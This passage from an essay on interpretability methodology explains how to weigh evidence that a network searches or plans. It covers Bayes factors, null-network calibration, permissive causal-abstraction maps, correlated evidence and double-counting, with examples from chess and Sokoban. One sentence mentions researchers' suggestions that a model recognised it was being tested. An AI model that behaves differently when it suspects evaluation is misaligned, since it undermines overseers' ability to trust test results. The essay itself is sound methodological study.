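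Hand-built networks may be easier to interpret than trained ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes making networks with known mechanisms either by compiling a program directly into the weights or by training a network to follow a chosen mechanism. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero, and that its features do not overlap as they do in trained networks. A tool tuned on compiled networks could therefore fail on realistic ones.

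They therefore trained more realistic transformers, 86 in total, to implement known circuits, the sets of components that carry out a computation. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and rewarded each transformer for responding as the original program would. They also penalised it if swapping the activations of any component outside the circuit changed the output, to keep the real computation inside the circuit.

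The tasks they describe are small programs and a sentence-completion task, not planning problems. No existing benchmark seems to contain both searching and heuristic networks for the same task. But researchers could use the same training method to make both kinds, with a route-finding program for the searching networks and a table of responses for the heuristic ones.

The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed is a more natural positive control, since its planning mechanism arose from ordinary training. But relying on such networks would bias the estimate. Researchers identified the mechanism with interpretability tools, so a collection of similar networks would leave out any whose search those tools had missed.

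*CircuitKIT* (2026) tested six tools on a circuit in GPT-2 Small for which earlier research had identified 15 important attention heads. Three tools selected components that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, but recovered only 60% to 67% of the known heads. Another tool recovered none. These results show that preserving the behaviour does not guarantee finding the mechanism, but the percentages are shares of one circuit's components, not sensitivities in the sense used here.

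The scores that researchers use to choose between circuits can also mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of candidate circuits from four discovery tools. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, a standard score rated the circuit that reproduced the behaviour less well as the better one. The calibration should therefore cover the whole procedure, including how researchers choose which circuit to examine.

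### Tests that can fit any algorithm

Some tests would give a positive result for almost any network. In causal abstraction, researchers write down an algorithm and look for an alignment map, a reversible function that translates a layer's activations into new variables. One of these variables should match a step in the algorithm, such as the score of a route. The researchers replace that variable's value with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

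Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every output, and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

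The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, but the researchers could often find one in practice. Their task required a language model to work out which of two people receives an object. With flexible maps, they reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, even though those models could not do the task.

If 99% of searching networks and 98% of other networks passed such a test, the Bayes factor for search would be 1.01. The perfect accuracy would provide almost no evidence about the mechanism, because the same procedure could have matched the network to an algorithm that looks up stored routes. Practical tests are not always this permissive. In another task, one of the algorithms stayed near 50% accuracy even with a flexible map, apparently because the map was not powerful enough.

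Testing the map on new cases makes the result more informative. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested it on names absent from its training data, accuracy was low. Linear maps, which can only rotate the activations, came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model.

Even linear maps can produce false positives. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that distinguishes between inputs and one that changes the output. They demonstrated this by finding a feature in a language model that appeared to implement an absurd rule, under which "man" takes a singular verb and "woman" a plural one, although the model does not follow that rule.

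They also found a feature in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to record whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. Changing it altered the answer as expected, but removing the directions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model seems to rely on them very little, though another part of the network might have compensated for their removal.

An absurd rule is a useful negative control because researchers can test for it in the same network they are studying. For example, they could confirm that the marker doesn't turn left whenever the balloon is red, then look for a feature that makes it do so. If the method often finds features for rules like this, finding one for a "planned turn" is weak evidence of planning.

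### The realist's reply and the problem of competing explanations

A mechanistic realist holds that a network implements a particular algorithm, even if researchers can construct maps to others. On this view, the algorithm exists, and the theorem shows only that unrestricted maps are a poor way to find it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) instead accepts that a network implements every algorithm that such a map can match to it, but argues that few of these make good explanations. A good explanation should predict what the network does with new inputs, which is likely only if the map uses representations native to the network. For example, if a network checks whether a price lies between two limits, the explanation should still hold when the currency changes.

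*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that a realist still needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. This is the problem of non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well, and the paper lists three others. Estimation error includes variation between datasets and random seeds, and missing statistical corrections. Misspecification means that even the best explanation a method allows fits badly. Researchers may also measure something other than what they make claims about, as when they treat decodability as evidence that a network computes something. Repeated trials and well-chosen null networks help with estimation error and mismatched claims, but the paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem.

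The example is a tiny network with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Components A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Disabling either component alone doesn't change the output, because the other is enough. An investigator looking for the smallest sufficient circuit could therefore report A or B, and no general preference for simplicity would be a reason to choose one over the other. But setting either component alone to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, so both matter, and only the circuit with both fits all the results.

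The disabling test has a Bayes factor of 1 between "A alone" and "A and B", while the new intervention rules out one of them. Redundancy also lowers sensitivity. If the marker's network contained both a search and a set of stored routes that usually agreed, disabling the search might not change the marker's moves, and the test would miss the search. An intervention that made the two disagree would be more informative.

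An investigator can sometimes compare H_G and H_N without identifying a unique algorithm. If ten algorithms fit the evidence equally well, the investigator can conclude that the network searches if all ten search, but not if only some do.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes a Bayesian approach. Researchers give each candidate explanation a prior probability and update it using data from the network. If several explanations fit equally well, the posterior probability stays spread across them, and researchers can choose the next intervention to distinguish between them. The proposal is only an outline, and researchers would still have to supply the probability of the data under each explanation, which they can estimate by calibration in the case of search.

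### From trial counts to a Bayes factor

Suppose an investigator tests 20 heuristic networks and none tests positive. The upper 95% confidence bound on the false-positive rate is still 13.9%, because at that rate the probability of 20 negative results in a row is 0.861^20, or 5%. With a sensitivity of 0.9, a positive result is then, conservatively, 0.9/0.139, or about 6.5, times as likely with search as without it. The next table shows how the result improves with more heuristic networks, under the same assumptions about how often each kind of network searches.

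| Null networks, all negative | Upper bound on false-positive rate | Bayes factor for search | Bayes factor for H_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 3.5 | 1.99 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 6.5 | 2.77 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 18 | 4.16 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 90 | 5.50 |

The last column rises slowly because, as explained earlier, it can't exceed 6. Going from 59 to 299 null networks makes the evidence for search about five times stronger but the evidence for H_G only a third stronger. Beyond that point, the investigator would do better to estimate more precisely how often each kind of network searches.

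The upper bound is deliberately pessimistic. To get the likelihood, the investigator can average over the possible false-positive rates, as Kass and Raftery recommend for unknown quantities. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the trials, the average after 20 negatives is 1/22, or 4.5%. The Bayes factor is then about 20 for search and 4.26 for H_G. Reporting the results from both the upper bound and the average shows how much the conclusion depends on the small number of trials.

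The sensitivity is also uncertain, but this usually matters less for a positive result. If 18 of 20 searching networks test positive, the lower 95% bound on the sensitivity is 72%. Using this with the upper bound on the false-positive rate lowers the ratio from 6.5 to 5.2. A single false positive among the 20 null networks would have a larger effect, raising the upper bound on the false-positive rate to 21.6% and lowering the ratio to 4.2 even with a sensitivity of 90%.

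These calculations treat the networks as independent draws from the relevant group. Twenty copies of one design that differ only in their random seeds may share a weakness, so they provide less information than 20 different designs.

### Scores and p-values

Many tests produce a continuous score, such as a probe's accuracy. A p-value is the probability that a null network would score at least as high as the network being tested. It differs from the likelihood of the observed score because it also counts higher scores that did not occur. It can't provide a Bayes factor because it doesn't take into account how searching networks score.

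Suppose the scores of null networks follow a bell curve, and the marker's network scores two standard deviations above their average. The p-value is then 0.023. The Bayes factor depends on the average score of searching networks. The next table gives this average in the same units, assuming that the scores of searching and null networks have the same spread.

| Average score of searching networks | Bayes factor for search |
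|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.08 |

If searching networks average 5, a score of 2 is unusual for a null network but even more unusual for a searching one. The score is therefore evidence against search, by about 12 to 1, even though it is statistically significant. Under these assumptions, no average for searching networks could give a Bayes factor above 7.4 in favour of search, although the reciprocal of the p-value, 1/0.023, is about 43. For the same reason, the 25 standard deviations in the study of place names are not a Bayes factor.

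When there are few calibration networks, an investigator can divide the range of scores into bands before the test and count how many networks of each kind fall into each band. Suppose there are four bands, and the marker's score falls in one that contains 9 of 20 searching networks and 2 of 20 null networks. Adding one to each count, as in Orseau and colleagues' formula for devices, gives likelihoods of 10/24 and 3/24. The Bayes factor is 3.3 for search and 1.95 for H_G. Adding one prevents an empty band from producing a likelihood of zero, which would imply certainty from only 20 networks.

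### What a null result is worth

A negative result is informative only if the test would probably have detected search. In Poldrack's data, Broca's area was inactive in 80.9% of language comparisons and 91.5% of other comparisons. The Bayes factor for finding no activity there is therefore 0.88, which lowers the probability of language only from 0.50 to 0.47.

The same can happen with a test that works well on hand-built networks but poorly on trained ones. In this example, the false-positive rate is 0.05 in both cases.

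| Sensitivity | Bayes factor for H_G if positive | Bayes factor for H_G if negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, as measured on hand-built networks | 4.15 | 0.51 |
| 0.3, the true value for trained networks | 2.67 | 0.86 |

An investigator who used the wrong sensitivity would lower the probability of H_G from 0.50 to 0.34 after a negative result, when it should fall only to 0.46. The positive result still favours H_G, but less strongly.

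If researchers test only null networks, they don't learn the test's sensitivity, which could be anywhere from 0.05, where the test does no better than chance, to 1. The Bayes factor for a negative result could then be anywhere from 1 to 0.44, so a failure to find search might provide no evidence or the strongest evidence a negative result can provide.

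## Allowing for dependence between behaviour and internal evidence

An investigator who tests the marker's network for search has usually watched the marker move first, and must combine the finding with that behaviour. Let B be the behaviour and E the finding. The chain rule of probability gives the likelihood of both:

P(B, E | H) = P(B | H) × P(E | B, H)

P(B | H) is the behavioural likelihood. P(E | B, H) is the probability of the finding among networks that fit the hypothesis and have shown this behaviour. The investigator can replace it with P(E | H), which the earlier examples used, only if behaviour and finding are conditionally independent given the hypothesis. Among goal-directed networks, and likewise among noisy-policy networks, those that show the behaviour would have to test positive as often as those that don't. This is unlikely, because the behaviour and the finding are both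 evidence about the same mechanism.

### The running example with behaviour added

Suppose B means that the marker takes a shortest route to the balloon through a maze not used in training. Suppose also that a network that searches does this with probability 0.9 and any other network with probability 0.3, both made-up numbers. The table covers the same 1,000 imaginary networks as before, with the same sensitivity of 0.8 and false-positive rate of 0.2.

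| Kind of network | Number | Take a shortest route | Also test positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed, searches | 300 | 270 | 216 |
| Goal-directed, does not search | 200 | 60 | 12 |
| Noisy policy, searches | 50 | 45 | 36 |
| Noisy policy, does not search | 450 | 135 | 27 |

The behaviour occurs in 330 of the 500 goal-directed networks and 180 of the 500 noisy-policy ones, so its Bayes factor is 1.83. Of those 330 networks, 228 test positive (69%), compared with 63 of the 180 (35%). Given the behaviour, the finding therefore has a Bayes factor of 1.97, and the two together have a Bayes factor of 3.62. With even prior odds, the probability of H_G rises to 0.65 after the behaviour and then to 0.78 after the finding.

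Multiplying 1.83 by 2.15, the Bayes factor for the finding on its own, gives 3.95. This is too high because it uses the rate of positive results among all 500 networks of each kind, although the behaviour has already ruled out most of the networks that don't search.

The order in which the investigator considers the evidence changes how much each piece contributes, but not the total. If the finding comes first, it contributes 2.15 and the behaviour then contributes 1.68, which again makes 3.62. Anyone who reports how much the internal evidence added should therefore say what they had already taken into account.

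The error grows when the behavioural evidence is stronger. Suppose the marker takes shortest routes through a long series of new mazes, which 90% of searching networks can do but only 1% of the others. The behaviour alone then has a Bayes factor of 5.49, and the finding multiplies this by only 1.07, to give 5.86. Multiplying the separate factors would give 11.8, which is impossible because the ceiling of 6 applies here too.

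Multiplying the separate Bayes factors can even change which hypothesis the evidence appears to favour. If the marker fails to take a shortest route in the original example but the test still indicates search, the separate factors are 0.53 and 2.15. Their product is 1.14, slightly in favour of H_G, but the correct Bayes factor is 0.78, slightly against it.

### Independence given the mechanism

A diagram of this example would have an arrow from the hypothesis to the mechanism, and arrows from the mechanism to the behaviour and to the finding. The only connection between behaviour and finding runs through the mechanism. If we knew whether a network searched, its behaviour would tell us nothing more about its test result, so the two are conditionally independent given M. They are still dependent given H alone, because the hypothesis leaves the mechanism uncertain. The investigator should therefore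 multiply the probabilities within each mechanism, and only then add:

P(B, E | H) = P(B | S) × P(E | S) × P(S | H) + P(B | not S) × P(E | not S) × P(not S | H)

Behaviour may also depend directly on the hypothesis, which adds an arrow from H to B. This is likely when H_G is a claim about behaviour. For example, a goal-directed network that looks up its moves in a table should take shortest routes more often than a wall-following network, although neither searches. The investigator needs a separate P(B | M, H) for each combination of mechanism and hypothesis. If goal-directed networks without search succeed with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, the Bayes factor for the behaviour rises to 2.17. The finding then multiplies this by only 1.76, for a combined Bayes factor of 3.81.

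In the extreme case, behaviour depends on the hypothesis but not on the mechanism. Suppose 90% of goal-directed networks and 30% of noisy-policy networks take a shortest route, whether or not they search. Within each hypothesis, the behaviour then gives no information about whether a network searches, so we can multiply the two Bayes factors to get a combined factor of 3 × 2.15, or 6.46.

An investigator who knows only the separate likelihoods can only put bounds on the joint likelihood. For safety arguments with correlated claims, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, state that the probability that two claims are both true is at least the sum of their probabilities minus one. The upper bound is the smaller of the two probabilities. In the running example, the joint likelihood could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.56 under H_G and from 0 to 0.26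 under H_N. The Bayes factor could be 0.85 or higher, so the separate likelihoods do not determine which hypothesis the evidence favours.

Neuroscientists sometimes handle this dependence by fitting one model to behaviour and brain activity together. In *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*, a joint model predicted rats' choices better than a model that used only the stimulus and the choices. In one region, it improved the log-likelihood on test data by almost 50%. *Building bridges between brain and behavior* warns that researchers who analyse the two separately and then link the results ignore measurement error, which biases the estimated relationship towards zero. An investigator who correlated noisy test scores with noisy performance scores could wrongly conclude, for the same reason, that they were nearly independent.

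### When a finding is worth less and when it is worth more

Observing the behaviour first usually changes the probability of the finding under both hypotheses. Whether the Bayes factor rises or falls depends on which probability changes proportionally more. In the running example, the probability of a positive test rises by 23% under H_G, from 0.56 to 0.69, and by 35% under H_N, from 0.26 to 0.35, so a positive test favours H_G less strongly once the behaviour is known.

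When search is rare, conditioning on the behaviour can instead raise the finding's Bayes factor. Suppose only 10% of goal-directed networks and 1% of noisy-policy ones search. A positive test is then probably a false positive under either hypothesis, and its Bayes factor is only 1.26. After the marker takes a shortest route, the probability of search rises to 25% under H_G but only to 3% under H_N. The Bayes factor for the finding rises to 1.61 because a true positive is now much more likely for goal-directed networks.

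Medical researchers meet the same problem when they give patients two tests. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call conditional independence a strong assumption and illustrate this with a repeated stool test for bowel cancer. The first test detected nine of ten cancers and the repeat missed the same one, so 90% were detected at least once. If the errors had been independent, the expected figure would have been 99%.

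The false positives tended to recur too. Fanshawe and colleagues' counts imply that a positive first test was 9.1 times as probable with cancer as without it, but a second positive after the first was only 1.8 times as probable. These ratios are imprecise because there were only ten cancers, but the second positive was clearly much weaker evidence of cancer than the first.

Errors in interpretability tests can depend on behaviour in a similar way, even among networks that don't search. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that three-quarters of these networks follow walls and the rest store a response for each balloon position, and that the test is positive for 5% of the wall-followers and 40% of the others. If 20% of the wall-followers and 60% of the others take a shortest route, the two kinds are equally common among the networks that take one. The false-positive rate among those networks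 is then 22.5%, compared with 14% overall.

Once the behaviour has been taken into account, the correct Bayes factor for the finding is 1.89, but using the overall rate would give 2.24. This is another reason to calibrate the test on null networks that reach the balloon about as often as the marker's network does.

### Probes trained on the agent's own behaviour

Sometimes the method itself creates the dependence. Bush and colleagues trained their Sokoban probes to predict where the agent would later step and push boxes. They could label each square only after the episode ended, so the labels are a record of the agent's behaviour. A probe's accuracy therefore depends partly on how predictable that behaviour is.

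Suppose 90% of goal-directed networks and 40% of noisy-policy networks move the marker regularly. Under either hypothesis, a probe for later moves succeeds on 95% of regular networks and 10% of erratic ones. The probe's success alone has a Bayes factor of 1.97 in favour of H_G. But an investigator who has already seen the marker move regularly should assign the probe's success a Bayes factor of 1, because it depends on the hypothesis only through that regularity. The correct combined Bayes factor is therefore 2.25, from the behaviour alone, whereas multiplying the separate factors would give 4.42.

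Regular behaviour can make both the probe and one trained on the raw board more accurate, so comparing the two, as Bush and colleagues did, removes some of this effect. A causal intervention can provide new evidence because it makes the agent do something that was not in the original record. Researchers can also train the probe on the correct solution in cases where the network does something different.

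### Overridden look-ahead in chess

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead on chess puzzles that Leela's network had solved, so their findings were already conditional on successful behaviour. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) studied puzzles that the same network got wrong. They adapted the logit lens, which passes an intermediate layer's activations through the network's output stage to show which move ranks highest at that layer.

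They applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to about 900,000 puzzles and found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", where the correct first move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the preceding correct moves had been played. For comparison, they collected 23,601 solved puzzles.

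They then repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. Replacing the activations at the third move's destination with those from an altered board had an unusually large effect on the correct first move, in mostly the same layers as in the solved puzzles. The effects were somewhat smaller, partly because the correct move already had a low probability. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for this test.

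For the ablation test, they cut the single attention link that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first's. They used 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the link displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all 4,095 other links in the same attention head and 5.8% when they cut just the strongest of those. When they cut the original link along with one in another head that partly backs it up, the figure rose to 44.4%. These are lower bounds on how often the network depends on look-ahead, because the information may also travel by other routes.

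Probes predicted the third move of the solution with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones. Probes on a randomly initialised network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so some of the difference may come from the positions themselves.

Look-ahead was therefore working in most of these puzzles, but the network's last layers ranked another move higher. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, which suggests that the override happens mainly in the final feed-forward layer. Most of the solutions (87.3%) involved a sacrifice, and the network usually selected a quiet move instead. Yet its value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it selected in 97.0% of cases.

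The training objective does not explain the override. Leela's policy network learns to match the results of a tree search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move.

They suspected a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they steered the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

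This is good causal evidence that the preference contributes to the override. But with steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than restore solutions the network had already computed. Some of the 71.7% may come from a general shift towards aggressive moves. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they ran the causal tests on only one network and did not identify how that network implements the preference.

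### What the override means for P(B | S)

These results are a reason not to assume that a network with a working search will almost always act on it. Across both puzzle sets, the network played the solution in 23,601 of 32,249 cases, or 73%. This rate does not estimate P(B | S), because the tests detect look-ahead rather than search, and the sets leave out puzzles that no layer solved. The rate probably also varies by situation, and an override should be rarer when the best move is also safe.

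The definition of search requires the result to guide action, so a look-ahead computation that the network completely overrides in one position would not count as search there. It is simpler to treat M as a property of the whole network and let P(B | S) include the chance of an override.

The next table shows how lowering P(B | S) from 0.9 to 0.7 changes the Bayes factors in the running example.

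| Evidence | P(B \| S) = 0.9 | P(B \| S) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 1.83 | 1.59 |
| Shortest route, test reports search | 3.62 | 3.27 |
| No shortest route | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| No shortest route, test reports search | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The change matters most when the marker fails but the test is positive for search. If search nearly always leads to success, the failure suggests a false positive, and the evidence as a whole favours H_N. If overrides are common, the network may well have searched and then done something else, and the same evidence favours H_G.

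The chess results also suggest that a test's sensitivity can depend on behaviour. A test that required 85% probe accuracy would detect look-ahead in the solved puzzles and miss it in the forgotten ones. The finding would then depend on behaviour even when the mechanism is held fixed, and error rates measured on successes would not apply to failures.

### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have long had to combine dependent evidence. They sometimes support one claim with two different arguments, called legs, hoping that each will compensate for weaknesses in the other. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled an example with the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

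One leg is thousands of tests without a failure. It depends on an oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. The other leg is a proof that the system meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is more likely to be wrong too, so both legs can fail together.

A second line of argument often helps. Under one set of assumed beliefs, either line alone leaves a 12% probability that the claim is false, and both together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the probabilities, as if the two were independent, would give 1.4% and greatly overstate the benefit.

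With other beliefs, adding a second leg can lower confidence in the claim, even though that leg would support the claim on its own. In one example, confidence starts at 0.8001. The proof alone raises it to 0.9659, and 10,006 tests without a failure raise it to 0.999627. With both, confidence is only 0.9671, so adding the proof to the tests makes the doubt about 88 times as large.

This happens because the imagined expert thinks fewer than 1% of systems are perfect and that an imperfect system would almost never pass a proof against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright also assume any system would pass against an incorrect one. The successful proof therefore raises the probability of an incorrect specification from 0.04% after the tests to 3.7%. If the specification is incorrect, the oracle is almost certainly wrong too, and in their model a wrong oracle never reports a failure,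 so the tests lose much of their value.

In the model, favourable evidence from even a single leg can lower confidence. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce it from 0.996 to 0.668, because such a long run of successes makes a faulty oracle more plausible. Littlewood and Wright chose extreme beliefs for some of these examples and take no position on whether real experts would hold them. In their numerical search, they found no case where successful tests reduced the confidence gained from a supportive proof.

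The same thing could happen with the marker if the behaviour and the internal finding both relied on the same assumption, such as that the mazes are new to the network. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the mazes were in its training data by mistake. If the mazes are new, 90% of goal-directed networks and 0.9% of noisy-policy ones solve them all by the shortest routes. A probe can read the entire route before the first move in 2% of goal-directed networks and 1% of noisy-policy ones, regardless of whether the network solves the mazes. If the mazes were in the training data, every network has stored the routes, so it solves all the mazes and the probe can read each route in advance.

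The behaviour alone then has a Bayes factor of 48 in favour of H_G and the probe result alone has one of 1.5, but together they have one of only 2.8. With even prior odds, adding the probe result lowers the probability of H_G from 0.98 to 0.73, because it raises the probability that the mazes were in the training data from 2% to 53%. An investigator could rule this out by generating the mazes after training, and the two results together would then have a Bayes factor of 200.

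## Avoiding counting the same evidence twice

Suppose five tests for search in the marker's network all come back positive. Each result on its own has a Bayes factor of 2.15 in favour of H_G, and multiplying the five together gives about 46. This must be wrong, because no amount of evidence about search can raise the Bayes factor above the ceiling of 6 in this example. The multiplication has counted some information more than once.

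Double-counting means multiplying in a factor whose information is already in the prior or an earlier factor. The chain rule avoids this by conditioning each new item on everything already used. If the earlier items guarantee that a finding will occur, its factor is 1 and it does not change the comparison.

The combined Bayes factor for the five tests depends on how their errors are related. If the errors are independent given the mechanism, all five tests are positive with probability 0.8^5 (0.328) when search is present and 0.2^5 (0.00032) when it is absent. Averaging over the mechanisms under each hypothesis gives a Bayes factor of 5.95. If the five tests repeat one measurement, the first result determines the other four, and the Bayes factor stays at 2.15.

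| Positive results | Separate factors multiplied | Independent given the mechanism | One measurement repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 4.00 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 5.32 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 46.4 | 5.95 | 2.15 |

With even prior odds, five positive results therefore give H_G a probability of 0.86 if the tests are independent and 0.68 if they are repeats. The naive multiplication gives 0.98.

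### Known facts that reappear as findings

Suppose the investigator set the probabilities of search at 0.6 and 0.1 partly because the marker's network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one move to the next. Researchers then report that information from earlier moves persists in its activations. In a mixed collection of networks, 80% of those that search and 20% of the others might show this persistence, mainly because searching networks are more often recurrent. Those rates would give a Bayes factor of 2.15. But if every recurrent network shows the persistence, the correct factor is 1.

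Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, calls this circular analysis of knowledge, in which researchers explain the same aspect of the data twice, first as a known fact and then as a discovery. Rubinov's toy example is an ambiguous picture of a duck throwing back its head that also looks like a skvader, a winged hare. Ducks in that position almost always look like skvaders, so the resemblance is no evidence of a skvader. Rubinov estimates that the problem has affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade.

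The remedy is to compare the finding with a benchmark that has all the known facts built in and is otherwise random. For the marker, this means measuring error rates on other recurrent networks. For example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses randomised networks that kept their trained word embeddings as a benchmark.

### The behaviour that prompted the investigation

Researchers often examine a network because it has done something interesting. Suppose the marker's shortest route through a new maze made the investigator suspect planning, so they started with odds of 1.83 to 1 instead of even odds. If they then enter the route as behavioural evidence, they count its factor of 1.83 twice. After including the positive test that followed, they get odds of 6.63 to 1 instead of the correct 3.62 to 1.

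The investigator should either set the prior odds using only what they knew before the marker moved, or keep the raised odds and not count the route as further evidence. The same applies if the behaviour has already raised their estimate of P(S | H_G).

Gupta and colleagues recommend a related rule for research on human-like misbehaviour in AI. If researchers suggest that a model recognised it was being tested, for example, they should treat this as a hypothesis that needs evidence beyond the behaviour that inspired it, and specify what would falsify it.

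### Several tests of one representation

Suppose a probe can read the route the marker will take from one set of activations. Disabling those activations makes the marker lose its way, and replacing them with activations from another maze makes it follow that maze's route. A stored route would explain all three results, so treating them as separate findings would overcount the evidence.

Suppose 20% of non-searching networks store routes and pass all three tests, while the rest pass none. Each test then has the usual false-positive rate of 0.2, but the rate for passing all three is also 0.2. If searching networks pass each test independently with probability 0.8, 51% pass all three. The Bayes factor for three positive results is then 1.67, lower than the 2.15 for one. Each additional positive result slightly favours a stored route, because networks with stored routes always pass and searching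 networks sometimes fail. Researchers can avoid counting the same evidence twice by running the whole set of tests on the calibration networks and treating the pattern of results as a single finding.

Some pairs of tests overlap more than others. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared two ways of predicting the effect of switching off a feature in a language model. One used a probe, and the other used the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations. When switching off the feature had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, while the probe did so in only 17–35%. For example, a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change if the feature is active only at earlier tokens.

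An investigator who has already counted a gradient estimate of a feature's effect learns little more from switching the feature off. Suppose the second test repeats the first result nine times out of ten and otherwise gives an independent result with the usual error rates. A second positive result then raises the Bayes factor only from 2.15 to 2.23, compared with 4.00 for independent tests. A probe and an ablation probably overlap less, but a stored route can still produce false positives on both.

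Running one test on many mazes raises the same problem, because all the results come from one network. Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for treating dependent observations as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

### Interventions that also change behaviour

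Suppose researchers overwrite the balloon position stored in the network, and the marker turns round. An investigator might count the turn once as goal-directed behaviour and again as evidence that an internal representation steers the marker. If the turn has a Bayes factor of 2.15, counting it twice gives a combined factor of about 4.6.

To avoid counting an intervention's result twice, the investigator can limit the behavioural record to runs in which nobody altered the activations. The result then counts once, as internal evidence conditioned on those runs. For example, Bush and colleagues steered their Sokoban agent onto the long route. The agent's usual preference for the short route belongs in the behavioural record, so only the switch to the long route is new evidence.

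The switch should have its own factor. Guo and colleagues prove that recordings of a model on ordinary prompts do not always determine the effect of an intervention. Two models could give the same outputs for every recorded activation, yet respond differently when researchers push the activations in a direction that no prompt produced.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

Suppose a network has 100 features, all unrelated to the marker's next turn. Each one independently matches the turn, left or right, with probability one half. A particular feature has a 1.1% chance of being right in at least nine of ten mazes, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 66%. An investigator who picks the best feature and reports its score on the same ten mazes therefore has a false-positive rate of 66%. Testing the chosen feature on ten new mazes reduces the rate to 1.1%.

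Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call this mistake circular analysis, or double dipping, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). They demonstrated it on brain scans of people judging pictures of objects. They first used all the scans to select the small cubes of brain tissue whose activity differed between conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier could tell apart both the types of object and the kinds of judgement with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers.

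When the researchers made the selection without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the kind of judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. The circular selection had created the judgement result from noise and exaggerated the object result, even though the classifier had never trained on the test runs. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one such analysis in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, though they don't think all these papers' main claims are wrong.

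They recommend testing on data that played no part in the selection. In cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, researchers must repeat the selection each time. Using all the data for both selection and testing is acceptable only if the selection could not favour the result when there is no real effect, as when anatomy alone defines a brain region. Choosing a network layer by its position would meet this condition, unlike choosing it by the probe's accuracy.

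Some interpretability researchers already split their data in this way. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divided 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training sparse autoencoders, 20% for scoring features and 20% for the final test. Splitting the data leaves less for each step. The twelve features that first seemed most selective responded most strongly to tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for an intervention.

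Another option is to account for the selection in the calculation. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews methods for doing so. In its simulations, researchers picked the candidate with the highest measurement and calculated a standard 90% confidence interval for its true value. The interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time when no candidate had a real effect, but 89% of the time when the effect was strong, because the best candidate then nearly always had the highest measurement. For the marker, the investigator could apply the same selection to each null network, picking the best of 100 features, and use the scores of the picked features to estimate the false-positive rate.

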